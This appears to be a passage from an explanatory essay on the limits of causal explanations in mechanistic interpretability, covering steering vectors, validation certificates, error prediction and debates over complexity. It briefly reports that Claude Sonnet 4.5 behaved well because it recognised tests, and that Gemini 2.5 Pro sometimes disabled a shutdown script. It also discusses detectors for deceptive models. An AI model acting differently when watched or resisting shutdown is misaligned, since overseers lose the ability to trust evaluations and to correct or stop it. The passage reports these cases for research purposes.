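Steering has a related problem. In the copying network, adding 2 to h₂ raises the output by 4, and so does adding 2 to h₂ and 7 to h₁, so the output doesn't determine a unique steering direction. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, under realistic conditions, many steering directions produce indistinguishable behaviour. It also shows that further assumptions can make the direction unique, for example that only a few underlying factors are active at once, or that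 the direction must work in several settings.

### Unstated assumptions

An explanation that depends on identification assumptions is easier to judge if researchers state them. These are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out the proposed explanation. For activation patching, one is that the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive pathway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether researchers state such assumptions.

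In one review of ten papers, none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some such assumptions in passing. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as enough to support a causal claim, and three partly did so. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and only one person coded them, so the audit can't establish how common the problem is. In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and publication details. They judged that between 19 and 26 papers substituted a validation score, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. As in the first audit, they recorded no section on assumptions, but an abstract can't show whether a paper has one, so the count of zero out of 30 adds little.

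Authors can also test an assumption without listing it. Lin and Liu record no test that could have falsified the claims in Wang and colleagues' original paper on the names circuit. Yet Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model disagree, and reported large failures. A list of assumptions would have made it easier to see which one they were testing. Lin and Liu ask authors to provide such a list, test at least one assumption, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false.

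### Do the claims outrun the evidence?

Joshi and colleagues placed 186 claims from 50 papers, and the method behind each claim, on Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. In 53.5 per cent of cases, the claim's wording suggested a higher rung than the method could support. The figure fell to 47 per cent when they stopped counting claims that reached the higher rung only through conventional phrases, such as "the circuit".

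Language models did most of the coding, and seven of them agreed only moderately about which rung the wording implied. The scheme also puts "encodes" and "represents" on the top rung, so an author who uses "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information would count as making a counterfactual claim. Joshi and colleagues say they measured how readers could interpret the wording, not what authors meant or whether their findings were correct.

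They call counterfactual claims about language models "largely unverifiable" without further supervision, based on Pearl's three steps for answering a counterfactual question. The steps are to infer the background conditions from what actually happened, make the change, and calculate the result with those conditions held fixed. As an example, they ask what a model would have written after "The Eiffel Tower is in" if layer 5 had held its activations from the Colosseum prompt. In their view, activation patching carries out only the second step, because it lacks a structural model for the other two.

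For a single forward pass, however, the other two steps are easy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes that a network contains no randomness of its own, so the input is the only background condition, and we have a record of it. The network's own equations are the structural model, and one more run gives the answer. For generated text, we would also need to keep the random numbers used to choose each token and specify how to reuse them after the change.

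Rerunning the network can't settle a counterfactual about a concept, such as "if the model had not thought it was in France", when rival explanations call for changing different activations.

### What a certificate can establish

Some errors come simply from running too few tests, or from stopping as soon as the results look good. Asiaee offers a statistical remedy for these. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and defines a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a behaviour that a patch recovers. The aim is to estimate the average score over all of them. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the true average lies within

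√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 2,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 0.03.

The formula isn't valid if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they like, because each look is another chance to be misled by luck. A simple correction that allows unlimited looks widens the margin to 0.07. Asiaee gets a much narrower margin with a method based on betting. The method assigns an imaginary gambler to each possible average m. The gambler starts with £1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m, on terms that would be fair if m were correct. If m is correct, the gambler's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. We can therefore rule out m as soon as the gambler has £20, however often we have looked.

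Asiaee tested this on circuits for the names task in GPT-2 Small. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.005. With this method, researchers can also concentrate on likely failures, as long as they give those tests less weight in the average. In the experiments, this helped find failures but could make it slower to certify an explanation that was already accurate.

A certificate applies only to the interventions the researcher chose. In another experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of an image classifier from 512 neurons to 256 and compared the smaller network with the original while swapping activations between images. When each neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best version of the smaller network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time and was quickly certified for at least 90 per cent agreement. With a 50 per cent chance, agreement fell to 69 per cent, and no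 version was certified at that level.

A certificate also does not show that an explanation is the only one. Asiaee tested circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads, and all five earned a certificate for recovering at least 95 per cent of the behaviour. The score is also capped at 1, so a patch that pushes the model too far counts as a perfect recovery. Asiaee says that the method deals with estimation and not identification. In the XOR network, the method could certify the sum circuit and the difference circuit equally well, and more tests would only make both certificates more precise.

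## What can causal explanations of a model be trusted for?

An explanation can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. In the XOR network, an explanation that mentions only the sum circuit or only the difference circuit is enough to predict the four answers. It isn't enough for someone who wants to stop the network from ever answering "true", because they have to disable both circuits.

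People might want a causal explanation of a chatbot's refusals for four purposes:

| Use | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one output | Why did it refuse this request? | Interventions on that run, with a stated comparison |
| Predict behaviour | Will it refuse the same request in Welsh? | Correct predictions on inputs unlike those that led to the explanation |
| Change behaviour | How can we reduce needless refusals? | The effect of the planned change on many separate prompts, including side effects |
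| Assure others of safety | Will it ever explain how to build a bomb? | Evidence that no other route leads to the harmful answer |

An explanation of why a model refused one prompt may not hold for any other. Developers can change a model's behaviour without a correct explanation, since editing a fact often works in layers where patching has little effect. Assurance requires the most complete explanation, because knowing how a model refuses harmful requests doesn't rule out another way it might comply.

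### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing how a model solves a task helps predict when it will answer incorrectly. They worked mainly with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on five tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, judging whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter. They took an algorithm for each task from earlier work and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate its variables in the model. Then they changed something that should not affect the right answer, such as the language or how a currency was written.

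Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the algorithm's variables correctly on the new input. In the names task, the key variable is whether the right name came first or second. Suppose it came first in the new sentence. The method copies the activations that encode this position into the model's runs on other sentences that it completed correctly. The model should then answer each of those sentences with the name that comes first in it. The more often it does, the more likely its answer to the new sentence is right.

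Huang and colleagues compared this with two simpler approaches. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives its own answer. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

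| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Prices, another currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Facts, other examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
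| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its lead on the reworded Harry Potter prompts was within the margin of error. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, and on exam questions the model's confidence did better (0.81 against 0.79).

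These comparisons change two things at once, because counterfactual simulation uses a different procedure and different activations. Training the same kind of probe on different activations is a fairer test of whether causal variables matter. Averaged over the ten changes, the probe scored 0.78 on activations that encode the causal variables, 0.71 at the last token and 0.68 on background activations. The causal variables were therefore more useful on average, but on reworded sentences in the names task, the probe scored 0.75 on the background activations and 0.67 on the causal ones.

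The method has to run the model on each new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't predict the model's behaviour on untried inputs. It also needs an algorithm to start from. For the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers knew only how models handle the multiple-choice format. The method still beat the others when the researchers added distracting text, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that partial understanding can be useful.

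A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't guarantee that a variable will predict the model's errors well. Predictions generally improved as IIA rose, but stopped improving once it was close to 100 per cent. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Anyone choosing a variable to monitor should therefore compare how well the candidates predict errors, as well as their IIA.

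### Steering works on some prompts

Steering is a common way to use an explanation to control a model. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested it on 40 sets of two-option questions about behaviours such as sycophancy. For each set, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for the unwanted answer from the average for the wanted one. They then added this direction to the model's activations at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the logit difference between the answers rose with strength.

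The effect of steering varied widely from question to question. On several datasets, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions, which an average can hide.

Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. Models were easier to steer when the wanted answer had a particular label, such as "B" or "Yes", even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they computed the direction. When they changed the instructions in the prompt, most directions still worked, though less well on average. Directions carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards things it does not already do.

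Tan and colleagues used two models that are now old. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied one of them, Llama 2, to find out why steering reliability differs so much across 36 of these behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the wanted and unwanted answers formed well-separated groups along the steering direction. A developer can check both before steering the model. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. The results are consistent with this, but they are correlations across datasets, and the same pattern could arise if something treated as one behaviour is actually several.

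Braun also computed directions from seven types of prompt. The directions differed clearly but worked about equally well, so one direction's success does not show that it is the only one for the behaviour.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts individual steering failures into groups. In the most common group, which made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures depending on the test, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction before steering. In another 10 to 27 per cent, the network was very sensitive to small disturbances at that point, and steering had almost no effect. A further 10 to 35 per cent looked like successes on every measured feature, so a developer who relied on these measurements would not have predicted them. In these cases the intended token ranked between second and fifth, so some were near misses.

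### The argument from complexity

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal of interpretability to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. The AI Frontiers commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this goal misunderstands what a model is. On this view, a neural network is a complex system in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, unlike clockwork, whose pieces have separate jobs. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

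The commentary also argues that a short account of a large model must leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, we could presumably replace the model with something far simpler. A short account will tend to omit the unusual cases in which no simple rule works, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

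This objection is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against a short explanation of a single behaviour, which doesn't have to contain everything else the model knows. How much the missing cases matter depends on what the explanation is used for. Suppose a simple rule correctly predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request 99.9 per cent of the time. The rule is probably good enough to explain an ordinary refusal. But if the chatbot gets a million requests a day, the rule is wrong about a thousand of them, and those are the cases a safety team needs to know about.

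AI Frontiers adds several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The commentary calls the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". These examples are good evidence that first impressions of a mechanism often fail to generalise, but they don't show that every mechanism would fail such tests.

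Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that networks resemble organisms more than clockwork, but argue that they can still be explained mechanistically. Biologists explain organisms this way by combining many methods. They divide a function into smaller ones, look for the part that performs each, intervene on those parts, and try to rebuild the function from what they have learned.

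Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on how an image classifier detects curves. The researchers grouped the neurons in its early layers by the patterns that activate them, then followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors to the input. To check that the curve detectors were not responding to particular curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. One of the researchers also set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, using the algorithm they had proposed, and its responses closely matched the original's. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe how early filters combine into lines and lines combine into curves.

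In reply to the argument from complexity, Kästner and Crook say that the same patterns recur throughout a network, so researchers don't have to study each parameter separately. They also think an explanation can be useful without describing individual parameters. For example, the image model CLIP classified an apple with a label reading "phone" as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both a thing and its written name, which makes it easy to predict that other labels will fool the model too.

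The curve circuit shows that a large group of parameters can implement a simple algorithm. But it is weak evidence about refusal in a chatbot, because curve detection happens early in the network and researchers can draw as many test curves as they like. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites results in language models as a further reason for optimism. Its author's team can explain behaviours about as complex as the names task with half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the original circuit for that task had 26 whole attention heads. But these smaller circuits come from small models that the team trained from scratch to have few connections. The essay also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests its author can devise.

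### Control without full understanding

Partial explanations can still be useful for control. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in December 2025, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

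The result shows that the original zero was not a reliable measure of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour elsewhere, even without a complete account of how the model recognises a test. The 8 per cent is less certain. The true figure could be higher, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, if the steering also disturbed something else. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size is a way to check for such disturbance.

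Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give "robust guarantees". Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises a more modest hope that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help, as long as developers also use other techniques. If the misses are independent, such a monitor would overlook about one concept in five at any given moment. That may be enough to catch a behaviour that appears in thousands of conversations, but not to rule out a rare one.

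A reader commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* explains that it is hard to guarantee an answer about a model because we would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it could make the answer wrong. Self-repair makes this harder, because a component that does nothing in ordinary runs may become active when another fails.

### Explanations that don't trace a chain

Other kinds of explanation avoid following influence from part to part. A topological explanation appeals to the overall pattern of a system's connections, or to the shape of its data. In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) gives a simple example from Olah. A network has to separate two groups of numbers:

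Group A: from −⅓ to ⅓

Group B: from −1 to −⅔, and from ⅔ to 1

Suppose the network has one hidden neuron, whose activation always rises, or always falls, as the input rises. The neuron can change the distances between points, but group A stays between the two halves of group B, so no single cut-off can separate the groups. With two hidden neurons, one can switch on above −½ and the other above ½, and the network can assign an input to group A when only the first is on.

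This explains why training fails, without mentioning any weights. It also covers every network of this kind, which no list of activations could. Rabiza adds the counterfactual that a network with two or more neurons would classify the data accurately. That goes slightly too far, because a second neuron makes accurate classification possible, but training still has to find suitable weights.

Few of the examples from larger networks are as convincing. In one of the best, Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that the filters in the first layer of image classifiers tend to form a loop, as edge detectors do when their angles run all the way round a circle. They fixed one network's first-layer filters in this arrangement and trained it on handwritten digits. It did much better on photographs of house numbers than networks with random or ordinary learned filters. However, they changed what the filters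 detect as well as the shape they form, so the improvement may come from edge detection rather than the loop. Rabiza accepts that much of this research shows only correlations, and calls such results "candidate explanations".

Topological explanations lose detail about particular outputs. A transformer has the same wiring before and after training, so the wiring alone can't explain why only the trained version refuses requests. The shape of its activations might explain this, but a developer still wouldn't know which component to change.

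Another alternative is to describe the statistical behaviour of the whole model, as AI Frontiers recommends for complex systems. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. With 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 0.03 per cent, or 300 in every million. Testers can calculate this limit without a theory of the model's internals, but they can't use it to predict which requests the model would fail to refuse. The limit also doesn't apply to attackers, who search for requests the model won't refuse instead of choosing them at random.

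AI Frontiers also favours representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and uses them to control a model. Steering is one form of this approach, so the uneven results that Tan and colleagues found count against it too. Researchers working at this higher level may not need to trace every component, but they still have to show that the chosen pattern has the same effect across prompts.

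In its pragmatic programme, the DeepMind team judges a method by whether it helps with a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a larger safety goal. The team recommends starting with the simplest method that might work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model. They changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. This supports their explanation, though a model with some tendency to resist shutdown might also comply with a firmer instruction.

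Proxy tasks also changed the team's view of sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into interpretable features. The team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly didn't. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also cites Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

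This programme does not require researchers to know why a method works, and the tasks it tests methods on can be poor proxies for the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". The detector would pass a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceived more carefully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that someone who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. The pragmatic programme relies on continued testing with new cases, which helps only if the testers think of cases that would expose a failure.

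### Rewriting "this head causes refusal"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include falsifiability in their definition of a mechanistic explanation. "This head causes refusal" is hard to falsify because it doesn't specify the prompts, the comparison or the size of the effect. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the exact quantity under study, the interventions that define it, and the rival explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. Lin and Liu's audit suggests that few papers state their assumptions this way.

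Suppose a researcher has tested head 3 in layer 14 of a chatbot. As before, Y is the logarithm of the probability of "Sorry" divided by the probability of "Sure". With invented numbers, a full version of the claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Variable | The head's output at the last token of the prompt |
| Intervention | Replace it with the head's output on a matching harmless prompt, and let everything after it recompute |
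| Prompts | 200 pairs of English requests, such as "How do I build a bomb?" and "How do I build a shed?", all different from those used to choose the head |
| Baseline | Y averages 4 on the harmful prompts and −2 on the harmless ones; the same swap in other heads of layer 14 lowers Y by 0.3 at most |
| Size of effect | Y falls by 1.2 on average (95 per cent interval 1.0 to 1.4), and falls on 160 of the 200 pairs |
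| Assumptions | The swap does not activate a normally dormant route, and Y is a good guide to whether the full reply is a refusal |
| What would refute it | On new pairs, Y falls by no more than 0.3; or it falls just as far when the replacement comes from a different harmful prompt |

The last test matters because any swap might disrupt the network. If swapping in the head's output from another harmful request also lowers Y by 1.2, the effect can't come from the head's information about harm.

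The claim becomes that, on English requests like these, replacing this head's output with its output from a harmless prompt removes about a fifth of the difference in Y between harmful and harmless requests. The model would still usually refuse, because lowering Y from 4 to 2.8 leaves "Sorry" about 16 times as likely as "Sure". A developer who disabled the head to reduce needless refusals should therefore expect little change.

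The researcher should also repeat the swap with later heads frozen at their ordinary values, because self-repair may be hiding part of the head's contribution. Neither result applies to requests in Welsh or prompts designed to bypass the model's safeguards, which would need their own pairs and baseline.
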